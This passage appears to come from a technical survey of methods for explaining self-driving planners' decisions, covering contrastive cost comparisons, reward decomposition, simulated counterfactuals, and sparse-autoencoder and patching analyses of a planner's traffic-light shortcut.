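A passenger who asks why the car braked usually has another action in mind, such as driving on or changing lanes. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why A rather than B?", where A is the action the car took (the fact) and B is the one it rejected (the foil). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) lists contrastive explanation among the three key areas of human explanation that Tim Miller identified. The right answer depends on the foil. If a car behind a slow lorry moves into the left lane, the lorry's speed explains why the car didn't stay behind it, but not why the car didn't go right. A contrastive explanation can compare what the policy computed for each option in the same scene, without changing the scene until the decision flips, as a counterfactual explanation does.

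### Planners that score their options openly

A planner that generates proposals and picks the cheapest already makes such a comparison, but one number per path gives no reasons. The Neural Motion Planner, which dates from 2019, spreads the number over a map. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe a network that takes in lidar data and a detailed road map and outputs a cost volume. This is a stack of seven grids, one for every half second up to three seconds ahead. Each grid covers the ground around the car in cells 20 cm wide, and each cell holds a cost for being there at that moment. A path s that passes through the positions s⁰, s¹, … costs

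C(s) = Σₜ cᵗ(sᵗ),

where cᵗ is the grid for time t. The planner samples many paths that the car could physically drive, looks up their costs and picks the lowest total.

Because the total is a sum, the difference between a chosen path A and a rejected path B splits exactly into moments:

C(B) − C(A) = Σₜ [cᵗ(Bᵗ) − cᵗ(Aᵗ)].

If B's cost is 150 higher than A's and 140 of that comes from the two-second mark, an engineer can look up the patch of road that ruled B out, but not necessarily why its cost is high. Training uses no labeled costs. It only requires the human driver's path to have a lower cost than the sampled ones, by a margin that grows with their distance from the human path and grows further if they hit something or run a red light. A patch can therefore have a high cost because a car is about to occupy it or because people rarely drive there. The detected objects don't show which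 reason applies, since they come from a separate branch of the network.

The learned costs improved the plans. With them, 0.78% of the planned paths would have led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 2.21% when Zeng and colleagues scored the same sampled paths with a hand-designed cost map. The model in *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) learns a similar cost map from cameras alone.

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, tied the costs to perception by computing them from the predicted occupancy of the road. QuAD develops this idea. Its total cost for a path is a weighted sum of named costs,

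J(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ).

Some of these costs ignore other road users. They penalise discomfort, speeding, leaving the lane's centre, crossing a solid line and straying from the route, and they reward progress. Others depend on ψ(q), the predicted probability that something will occupy the point q on the road at a given time. The collision cost is

w Σₜ (T − t) · max ψ(q),

where the maximum runs over points inside the car's own outline at step t. The factor T − t makes early collisions count for more. With ten steps of half a second, a 30% chance of occupied ground at step 2 adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 before weighting, and the same chance at step 8 adds only 0.6. Two further costs penalise driving close to other vehicles, one for gaps in front and behind and one for gaps at the sides.

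An engineer can subtract the named costs of two paths and find, for example, that the car stayed in its lane because the collision cost of changing lanes outweighed the gain in progress. The order of training helps make this explanation accurate. Biswas and colleagues first train the occupancy model on where road users actually are, then freeze it and fit only the weights wᵢ to an expert's driving, so the second stage can't change "occupied" to mean whatever the expert avoided.

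A planner can have readable costs without driving worse. In simulated highway scenarios designed to be dangerous, QuAD reached its goal without a collision or traffic violation in 84.7% of cases, compared with 51.6% for the Neural Motion Planner, 76.3% for the planner of Sadat and colleagues, and 91.6% for the expert. QuAD's own developers ran this comparison in a single simulator, and highway driving suits a planner that samples paths along lanes. The explanation also goes no further back than ψ. If the network wrongly predicts that the next lane is occupied, the costs faithfully explain why the car stayed in its lane, but not what the network mistook for a vehicle.

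### When one sub-score decides

Other planners predict the sub-scores themselves with a neural network, as DrivoR does. Consider a planner that uses a similar rule, with a traffic-light score as an extra gate:

total = NC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

A car approaches a red light, and the planner has two proposals left. The numbers below are invented.

| Predicted sub-score | A: stop at the light | B: drive on |
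|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Traffic light compliance (TLC) | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Progress (EP) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Comfort (C) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Weighted average of the last three | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The planner stops because of the traffic-light score. Without that gate, B would win by 0.91 to 0.71. Because the gates multiply, ratios are easier to compare than differences. The traffic-light score is 3.3 times higher for A, the weighted average is 1.3 times higher for B, and the collision score hardly matters. With everything else fixed, the car would have driven on if the predicted traffic-light score for B had been above 0.76.

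This account of the last step is exact, because the planner does compute its choice this way. But the 0.30 comes from a network that learned to reproduce the scores of a program with access to the colour of the light. The network may do this by recognising red lights, or through a shortcut, such as giving a low score to any path past a standing queue. The label describes what the developers trained the score to predict, which may differ from the cue the network uses. To find the cue, an investigator would have to change the light in the scene and recompute the sub-score, or trace the sub-score back to features inside the network.

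### Splitting a reward into its parts

A similar comparison is possible for drivers trained by reinforcement learning. Many of them learn a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. It estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the driver takes a now and follows its usual policy afterwards. The driver then picks the action with the highest Q-value. Designers usually build the reward from several parts, such as a bonus for progress and a penalty for crashing, but ordinary training adds them up before the driver learns anything. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. The driver learns a separate value Q_c for every type of reward c and chooses by the sum:

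Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The method as a form of explanation goes back to 2019 and to Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They compare a chosen action a₁ with a rejected one a₂ through the differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive Δ_c is a reason for the choice and a negative one a reason against it. Suppose a driver brakes behind a cyclist instead of overtaking:

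| Reward type | Braking compared with overtaking |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | +4 |
| Keeping to lane rules | +3 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Progress | −5 |
| Energy use | −0.5 |

Real reward functions can have ten or more parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs all the negative ones together. The negative reasons here add up to 5.5. Avoiding collisions contributes only 4, but adding lane rules brings the total to 7, so these two form the explanation. A second set, here just the loss of progress, shows why both are needed. Without lane rules only 4 would remain, and the loss of progress exceeds that. In short, the car braked because of collision risk and lane rules, despite the slower progress.

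What the separate values mean depends on how the driver learned them. An older scheme, called HRA, trains each Q_c as though the driver would afterwards care only about reward type c. The value for progress then estimates what the car would earn if it pursued only progress from then on, and the value for safety what it would earn if it pursued only safety, although the same car can't do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the result in a small grid world with gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, an HRA agent kept walking into a wall. For that move, its value for gold included gold it would fetch later and its value for treasure included treasure it would fetch later, whereas stepping onto the treasure would have ended the game before it could fetch the gold. Their scheme instead updates every Q_c on the assumption that the driver will next take the action with the highest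 total value. They prove that these values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table.

In a simulated moon landing, the agent landed well, but the separate values showed that the crash penalty had hardly any influence on its choice to fire the main engine close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. That choice depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, the small bonuses for speed and position that designers add to help an agent learn.

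*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such bars help people understand simulated highway drivers. The study trained four drivers with different priorities. One, "Fast and Furious", got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. The 127 participants had to say which of two goals a driver put first, or whether it was indifferent. People who saw the bars did significantly better overall. For Fast and Furious, they answered 55% of the comparisons correctly when the bars came with situations where the choice of action mattered most, and 44% when the situations were random. Those who watched videos without bars got 26% and 18% respectively. The bars did not make participants more confident or more satisfied.

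Septon and colleagues trained their drivers with HRA and describe the bars as reflecting the "true decision-making policy". That is right about the choice, because an HRA driver picks the action with the highest sum of bars. But the bars don't show what the driver will go on to do, so a tall bar for changing lanes does not predict how many lane-change points it will collect.

Some driving systems choose actions with one network and learn a separate value estimate only to help with training. *DriveZero* (2026) describes one whose value estimate has eight channels that add up exactly to the total reward. Developers can use the channels for diagnosis, but training uses only the total to improve the policy. The channels show the rewards predicted for a situation, which may not match what the policy responded to. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits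 each expected reward by the time step at which it should arrive. A passenger could then learn whether the car braked because of a risk one second away or ten seconds away.

Networks that learn by imitation have no reward to split.

### CEMA: simulating what else could have happened

The answers so far refer to the car's own aims, such as progress or safety, but people also want to hear about other drivers, such as one who cut in. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, a method that gives both kinds of answer. CEMA requires a model that can simulate traffic from a given moment with some randomness. In the paper's tests, it explains the actions of IGP2, a modular planner that estimates the goals of nearby vehicles and searches through sequences of manoeuvres.

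In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA proceeds in three steps:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 possible continuations. The other vehicles may pursue different goals in each, so the car changes lanes in some and not in others.
3. It compares the continuations with a lane change to those without.

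To find the aim, CEMA subtracts one group's average rewards from the other's. Suppose the car reaches its goal in 14 seconds on average in the 60 continuations where it changes lanes, and in 19 seconds in the other 40. If no other part of the reward differs as much, the answer is that changing lanes saves time. To find the outside cause, CEMA describes the other vehicles by yes-or-no features, such as "slows down" or "is slower than us", and fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them. If the vehicle ahead slows down in 54 of the 60 continuations with a lane change and in only 8 of the other 40, "slows down" gets a large weight. CEMA computes separate weights for the time before the lane change and from its start onwards, because the same feature can favour a lane change early on and count against it later. A program then turns the top causes into sentences such as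 "Because vehicle 1 is slowing down."

The ranking follows a theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what really happened and picking the factor that most reliably goes together with the outcome. Correlations among simulated continuations are better evidence of causes than correlations in recorded driving, which are poor evidence, as in the dashboard light story by de Haan and colleagues. This is because the simulator varies what the other drivers do and the planner responds. Simulated correlations can still mislead when two features always occur together. In the lane-change scenario, the vehicle ahead slows down to turn right, and regression can't show which of the two the planner reacted to if no continuation separates them.

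The causes CEMA found agreed with expert explanations in all four test scenarios. The main causes stayed the same when Gyevnar and colleagues raised the number of vehicles in the lane-change scenario to 20, which gave 180 features, most of them irrelevant. CEMA needed few simulations to find the causes, and less accurate predictions of what other drivers would do had little effect. The expert explanations come from the paper that introduced IGP2, so they are a reasonable guide to what that planner does, but four scenarios are a small test.

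In the user study, 54 people first watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Then 200 others rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers did not highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. Participants who filled in a trust questionnaire after reading explanations reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars (0.11 points) than those who filled it in before.

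The trust result is weaker evidence for CEMA than it looks, because most of the explanations participants had read were human ones. Trust rose with the ratings people gave CEMA's explanations, but people who already like self-driving cars may rate everything about them more highly. The raters also did not know what the planner had computed. They judged whether an explanation was convincing, so the study measures plausibility, and the evidence for faithfulness comes from the four scenarios.

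CEMA would be much harder to apply to an end-to-end model than to IGP2. IGP2 works with positions, speeds and named manoeuvres, which take little computation to simulate a hundred times. An end-to-end policy reacts to images, so each continuation would need realistic camera footage, and the driving world models that Zhang and colleagues tested were not reliable enough to supply it.

A later method, AXIS, lets a language model choose which simulations to run. The model can simulate what would have happened if a certain vehicle had been absent or had acted differently, and it revises its explanation after each result. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports more correct explanations for every language model tested. For four of the models, the accuracy of predictions about the car's goal rose from about 24% to 46%. Language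 models can also overstate a result, as when one wrote, based on a few simulations, that a car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid another vehicle.

### Graphs of observed behaviour

An investigator without access to the planner can still observe what the car does. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a model of driving from 830 recorded scenes in nuScenes. They described each moment with eleven features expressed in words, such as "slow", "crosswalk nearby" and "pedestrian nearby", and labeled each action, for example "brake" or "turn left". Each combination of features is a state, represented by a node in a graph. Arrows between the nodes show which actions the car took in each state and how often each action led to each next state.

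The researchers write down possible desires by hand to infer intentions from behaviour. Each desire consists of a set of states and the actions that would fulfil it there. For example, a moving car with a crosswalk and a pedestrian in front of it fulfils the desire "let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk" by braking or stopping. The strength of an intention in state s is the total probability of all paths through the graph that start at s and fulfil the desire. If the car goes from s to a crosswalk with a pedestrian in 70% of cases and then brakes in 80% of those, and no other path fulfils the desire, its strength is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The list also includes undesirable aims, such as ignoring a stop sign, so the graph can help an auditor look for dangerous habits.

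The same graph can be used to answer "why would the car brake here?" with "because it intends to let the pedestrian cross", but this means only that cars in such states usually went on to brake for pedestrians. As with the two policies that shared a screen, policies that respond to different cues can produce identical graphs, and be assigned the same intentions, if the recordings never separate those cues. The choice of features causes a similar problem. The maps in nuScenes don't record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues assume that every light is red. A car that correctly drives through a green light then appears to fail to fulfil the desire to stop.

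Human drivers also drove the cars that recorded the nuScenes scenes, so the intentions in this graph are those of people. The procedure works equally well for them because it doesn't depend on how the driver decides. This may be useful to a regulator, who can use the graph to show, without the manufacturer's help, that a fleet often fails to slow down near cyclists. To explain why one car failed to slow down, the regulator would need access to the policy.

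Fitting a simpler model to the policy's answers has the same problem. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) train a decision tree to copy an agent's choices, then use the tree to answer "why not?" questions about the agent. The tree's explanations are correct for the agent only where the two work the same way, and agreement on actions can't establish that, as Samadi and colleagues showed with their student networks.

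### Tracing a choice to events in training

A preference for one action over another also has a history, and *D'BEAST* reconstructs it for a simple driver. The driver stores one Q-value for each combination of situation and action in a table. After each step in training, it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next situation, γ the discount on later rewards and α the size of the correction. *D'BEAST* keeps a log of all these corrections. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained driver exactly, so a researcher can leave out one event, replay the rest and see which action the driver would then prefer.

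The study examines "bad experiences", which range from crashes and leaving the road to touching the edge of the lane. FULL is the driver trained normally, SKIP is trained without the bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE is trained with them but without their penalties. The drivers learn in the CARLA simulator in stages, ending with a 232-metre loop that has four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The table shows how many times each driver reached the goal from 40 test starts when the researchers altered only the bad experiences of that stage.

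| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the loop and with the pedestrian, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the whole experience. When a policy trains on a trip off the road without its penalty, the remaining reward may come mainly from the progress made on the way, so the policy may learn to prefer the action that led off the road. If the whole trip is removed, the policy learns nothing from it about that action.

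To explain a single decision, the researchers look at the last few choices before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE fails and find one where FULL would have acted differently. FULL's action is the fact, and the failing driver's action is the foil. They then search for the smallest group of bad experiences that changes FULL's choice when the experiences, or just their penalties, are removed. In 46 of 47 such decisions, a small group was enough to make FULL choose the foil, and in 25 of the 47 a single experience was enough.

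In one of these decisions, FULL steers left and brakes at a junction, while SKIP drives straight on with the throttle open and leaves the road. The search finds one event, in training episode 435, where the driver went straight with the throttle open in the same situation and left the road.

| Training log | Value of left and brake minus value of straight and throttle | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
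| Complete | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Event kept, penalty removed | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Event removed | −1.49 | Straight and throttle |

The whole event contributes 6.14 + 1.49 = 7.63 points in favor of the choice. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of these points, and the rest of the event accounts for the other 1.97, mainly because leaving the road ended the episode and any chance of further reward. The driver would therefore have made the right choice even without the penalty, though by a small margin.

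Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed a decision, but this is a weak comparison because most entries in a table are unrelated to one another. A better comparison is to remove ordinary, unpenalised attempts at the foil in the same situation. That changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had any such attempts, so bad experiences did not always fully explain a decision. Many of the driver's choices are also nearly ties. On the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009, and a small change can reverse a choice that close. FULL itself passed through the situation under study in only 38 of 140 cases, because the situations come from the failing drivers' routes.

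Part of the difference on the full task, 33 goals against none, may come from the amount of missing training. Bad experiences made up about 22% of the training steps in that stage, and the researchers did not test a driver that had lost an equal number of ordinary steps. They also trained each stage only once. A replay can't show what a driver would have learned if it had never left the road, because that driver would have explored other things.

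The driver has no camera and receives only seven coarse features: its speed, steering, position in the lane and direction relative to the route, and the type, distance and position of one object. With so few features, different situations can share one table entry, so an event in episode 435 can directly affect a choice made much later. In a deep network, every training step adjusts parameters that all scenes share. Removing one event would slightly change the values everywhere, and thousands of other events might matter about as much. Measuring their influence exactly would require retraining the network for every group of events under suspicion. Faster methods estimate the effect, but *D'BEAST* leaves open how accurate such estimates would be for a driving network. The small table could at least be used to test these methods, since the true answer there is known.

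## Finding the features inside the network that drive the choice

A network may predict a low traffic-light score because of the red light or because of the queue of cars waiting at it, and the score alone doesn't show which. The network computes the score from the camera image through layers of numbers, called activations, that are different for each scene. If researchers could find which parts of the activations represent the light and the queue, they could change one of them and see whether the score changes. Studying a network's internal workings in this way is called mechanistic interpretability.

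### Why single neurons mix meanings

A typical neuron, meaning one of the numbers in a layer, responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find features by looking at single neurons. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, give the usual explanation: networks often learn more features than a layer has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. A feature is then a direction in the space of activations, that is, a fixed pattern across many neurons. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

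Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three things:

| What is in the scene | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Parked van | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean a pedestrian or a van. The two neurons together distinguish them, because the three patterns point 120 degrees apart. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its value in a feature's pattern and adding the results measures how strongly that feature is present.

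This works only when few features are active at once. A red light of strength 2 and a pedestrian of strength 1 together give the activations (1.5, 0.87). The match with the pedestrian pattern is −0.5 × 1.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is about zero, so the pedestrian appears to be absent. Real layers have hundreds of neurons and much more room, but the same interference occurs.

### What a probe can read

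A linear probe is a small model that predicts some fact y from the activations h of a frozen network. A common version chooses weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (wᵀhᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over training scenes and λ keeps the weights small. If the probe predicts y well in new scenes, the activations contain y in a form that a weighted sum can extract. As *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the network's output depends on y. In the terms used earlier for detected objects, a probe establishes that a fact is present, not that the decision uses it.

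*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can decode information from a driving model's early layers before the model's planner can use it. The paper studies ORION, a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and produces both language and a driving path. ORION's whole plan passes through a single vector of 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers update in turn before a separate planner turns it into a path. A probe trained to predict the navigation command from this vector was right 97.7% of the time after the first layer, against 16.7% for guessing. But when ORION's own planner received the vector from that layer, the path was no better than one from a vector that no layer had processed. The path error reached its minimum, 2.11 m, only after the last layer. Newly trained readouts recovered much of the planning information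 from layer 1, so it was already there, but in a form that the planner couldn't use.

ORION also shows why a good probe may reveal little about how the path is chosen. In these tests the true command separately selects which of the planner's candidate paths to keep, so the car would follow the command even if the copy inside the vector had no effect. The 97.7% may also be somewhat inflated, because frames from one route could end up in both the training and the test data.

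A probe also needs a baseline, because some things are easy to predict even without a driving network. For example, the future position of a car that is driving straight can be predicted from its present position and speed. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained on the policies' activations with probes trained on their raw inputs. The probes predicted which of 64 squares around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The activations gave better predictions than the raw inputs, but mostly for simple movements such as driving straight. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late to help.

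Jeon and colleagues then altered the activations to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle, and the car's own plan moved towards a safer path. This is evidence that the plan depends on the prediction. However, they read the plan with a second probe, so the experiment shows a change in that probe's output, not in how the car drives.

Developers can also build a probe into the planner so that its output determines the choice. Some planners start from random candidate paths and refine them over many steps. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a probe predicts from the early steps how good each path will be, and the planner finishes refining only the most promising one.

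### Concepts that the user chooses

Concept activation vectors add a test of influence to the probe. The user collects inputs that show a concept, such as dark objects, and inputs that don't. A linear model separates the two groups in the activations of one layer, which gives a direction v for the concept. The method then asks whether a small push along v would raise the output of interest, f:

∂f/∂h · v > 0.

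The concept's score is the share of test inputs for which this holds. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to robots under the name BaTCAVe. Since many slightly different directions may separate the two groups about equally well, BaTCAVe samples a range of them and reports both the mean and the spread of the scores. A wide spread means the explanation could easily have been different.

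BaTCAVe's best result came from a small wheeled robot that had learned to avoid an orange box. Many of the 20 engineering students who saw the training images guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange. BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score than orange, and when the researchers varied the brightness of the box, the network's confidence changed accordingly.

The driving experiment is less convincing. Sagar and colleagues trained a policy to drive round a simulated track and tested which concepts explained its sharper turns. Black shades, which stand for the road, scored only about 5% higher than green ones. Cones scored about half as much as random images, which could mean the policy ignored them or the test couldn't detect them. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that distant cones cover too few pixels to produce a clear signal, and that the quality of an explanation depends on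 which concepts the user thinks of testing.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of a frozen one as a combination of a few features out of many. For an activation vector x, the TopK version computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x)),  x̂ = W_dec z.

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a value. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones that remain. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each feature, which holds that feature's pattern across the neurons, and x̂ is the sum of the active patterns. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error

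L = ‖x − x̂‖².

Because the autoencoder can use only k features for each scene, it does best if it learns patterns that recur across scenes. Older versions, such as the one *Llama Scope* (2024) describes for language models, penalize the total size of the features instead of using TopK. The advantage of TopK is that the designer sets the number of active features directly.

A feature that never makes it into the top k never improves, and researchers call it dead. A common remedy is to add a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

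In the two-neuron example, suppose that W_dec holds the three patterns, W_enc measures the match with each, and k is 1. A red light alone is reconstructed perfectly. The red light with a pedestrian, (1.5, 0.87), is reconstructed as (1.5, 0), which loses everything the pedestrian added on neuron 2. A planner given the reconstruction instead of the original might fail to brake for the pedestrian. *RAVEL* (2024) points out that, in general, the translation into features is reversible only if the reconstruction error is zero.

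The features also come without labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) found that, in those models, the features stand for a single thing far more consistently than the original neurons do, by a measure based on a large user study. A person still has to look at each feature and decide what it stands for.

### From reading a feature to changing it

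Activation patching tests whether a feature, or any other internal quantity, affects the output. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, for example the same junction with a green light and with a red one. The researcher runs the network on both and stores the activations. A third run uses the green image again, but with one activation a replaced by its value from the red image. The effect is

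M(green image, a from red image) − M(green image),

where M is some number computed from the output, such as the planned braking. Suppose the planner brakes at 0.1 m/s² for the green light, at 3.0 for the red one and at 2.2 in the patched run. The patched activation then accounts for 2.1 of the 2.9 m/s² between the two lights, or 72%.

Every activation of interest needs its own run, which, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes, becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. For feature i with value zᵢ, average value z̄ᵢ and output f, it computes

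αᵢ = ∂f/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ).

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features at once. The estimate can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off, for the same reason that a gradient heat map can miss a red light. If a sub-score is f = max(0, 1 − z) and the feature's value is z = 3, the gradient is zero and so is the estimate α. But setting the feature to an average value of 0.4 would raise the sub-score from 0 to 0.6. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching to find candidates and activation patching to check them.

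In a feature intervention, the researcher sets one feature of the autoencoder to a chosen value, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network on it. Setting the feature to zero shows what happens without it, and raising it shows what it pushes the output towards. The value does not have to come from a real scene, which makes the method flexible, but the network may then receive activations it would never produce itself.

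Much of the groundwork comes from neighbouring fields such as motion forecasting. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied networks that forecast how road users will move. They subtracted the activations for slow vehicles from those for fast ones to get a speed direction, which they refined with a sparse autoencoder. Adding this direction to the activations changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to the amount added, with a setting of −50 lowering the speed by about 50%. But the direction for "faster" was only 9.5 degrees from the one for "accelerating" and 7.8 degrees from the one for "vehicle rather than pedestrian". Moving the activations along the speed direction therefore also moves them along the other two, so labelling it "speed" is partly a matter of choice.

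For robot arms, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports internal directions for how fast and which way the arm moves, and these causally affect the chosen action. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature that became active whenever the gripper was lined up above an object. When they kept this feature's activation high, the simulated arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Few features were this general. In one layer, their classifier labeled 98% of the features as memories of particular training episodes when the policy was trained on a small dataset, and 95% when it was trained on a larger and more varied one.

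### The features behind GTRS's sub-scores

Motzkus and Bernhard applied these tools to two driving planners, GTRS and iPad, that score many candidate paths and pick the best. iPad predicts an overall score, while GTRS has a separate output head for each NAVSIM sub-score, such as progress or traffic light compliance. The researchers placed the autoencoder directly before the scoring module, where the planner has one vector for each candidate path. The scores depend only on these vectors, which contain what the planner has retained about the scene and the path. The same scene therefore produces different features for different paths, so an engineer can compare the features of the chosen path with those of a rejected one.

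The researchers interpret each feature by looking at the scenes where it is most active and those where it contributes most to the score. They also group features that tend to be active together, which produced clusters for junctions and lane markings, for following other vehicles, and for straight roads. Another method, concept relevance propagation, traces a feature's contribution back to the camera image and draws a heat map for that feature alone. These maps can mislead because a feature may stand for the weather or the car's own speed, which have no location in the image, and because the structure of GTRS's image network tends to brighten the centre of the map whatever the feature is.

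Motzkus and Bernhard also removed whole inputs and checked whether the features changed. Removing the rear camera from the iPad planner changed none of them, and there was no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. Both tests indicate that iPad ignores the rear camera, so an explanation of one of its decisions that cites a car seen only in that camera would be false, however sensible it sounded. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on the NAVSIM data ignore the rear camera too, since good scores on that data don't seem to require it.

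Their most useful distinction is between a feature being active and its being used. Activation shows that the network has registered something. Attribution measures how much this contributed to the score of a particular path. They pass the score R backwards through the network in shares,

Rᵢ = R · zᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ the weight that the next step gives it. Suppose a feature for left-turn markings has activation 4 and weight −0.1, and a feature for a car ahead has activation 1 and weight 0.9. The markings are four times as active, but they contribute −0.4 to the score and the car contributes 0.9.

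Similarly, in one of the recorded scenes, the features with the highest activation were mostly not the ones with the highest attribution. A feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active because the car could have turned left, but its attribution for the chosen path was negative because that path went straight. A list of features ranked by activation would have put this one near the top but, like a display of detected objects, would not have shown that the markings counted against the choice.

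### Cars ahead and the traffic-light score

To link features to individual sub-scores, Motzkus and Bernhard compute what they call a circuit, a sparse map of which features influence which heads. They first use attribution patching to rank all the features for each head. They then use activation patching on the top candidates, setting each one to its average value and measuring how much the head's output changes. Finally, they discard every link that is weak compared with the strongest one for that head.

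They did this for the features that are active when a vehicle is directly ahead. These features influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights, though one would expect them to affect only the collision scores and progress. Feature 58 was a clear example. Motzkus and Bernhard's explanation is that a car close in front often means a junction or a red light in the training data, so the network has learned to treat the car as evidence about the light. This real planner uses the same shortcut as the invented one, which gives a low traffic-light score to any path past a standing queue.

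The same features are also useful for scoring collision risk. When the researchers recomputed the circuit for paths that would probably hit the car ahead, the features' influence on the two collision-related heads grew substantially. Deleting the features to protect the traffic-light score would therefore damage the collision scores.

It is unclear how serious the shortcut is. The circuit records only the average size of a change, not its direction, so it doesn't show whether a car ahead makes the planner too strict or too lenient about lights. Motzkus and Bernhard also didn't edit the scenes, for instance by removing the queue from a red light. On NAVSIM, GTRS with the autoencoder scores 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying lights, so the shortcut does almost no visible harm there, but that may be because nearly every red light in the data has a queue.

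Another problem is that the traffic-light head gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, because it predicts that a path will not break the rule. Attribution methods identify what raises an output, so they can find little when a high output reflects an absence. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should predict violations instead, so that a high output would correspond to something in the scene.

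### Inserting the autoencoder and switching features off

Interventions require the planner to run on the autoencoder's reconstruction, and this alone changes how it drives. The table shows GTRS's EPDMS (the extended NAVSIM score, from 0 to 1) with TopK autoencoders of different sizes and no features switched off.

| Features in the autoencoder | Active at once (k) | Variance reproduced (%) | EPDMS |
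|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2 | 0.552 |

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 features because it reproduced the activations best and had the clearest separate features for the car's speed, acceleration and route command. It lowers the driving score by 0.027 points. The version with 128 features loses only 1.9% of the variance in the activations, but a fifth of the driving score. Evidently, even a small loss of variance can greatly affect the choice of path, perhaps because many candidate paths have nearly equal scores. The largest version drives better than the original planner, although it was trained only to reproduce the planner's activations.

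They then zeroed three features in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it.

| Measure | Autoencoder only | Three features zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
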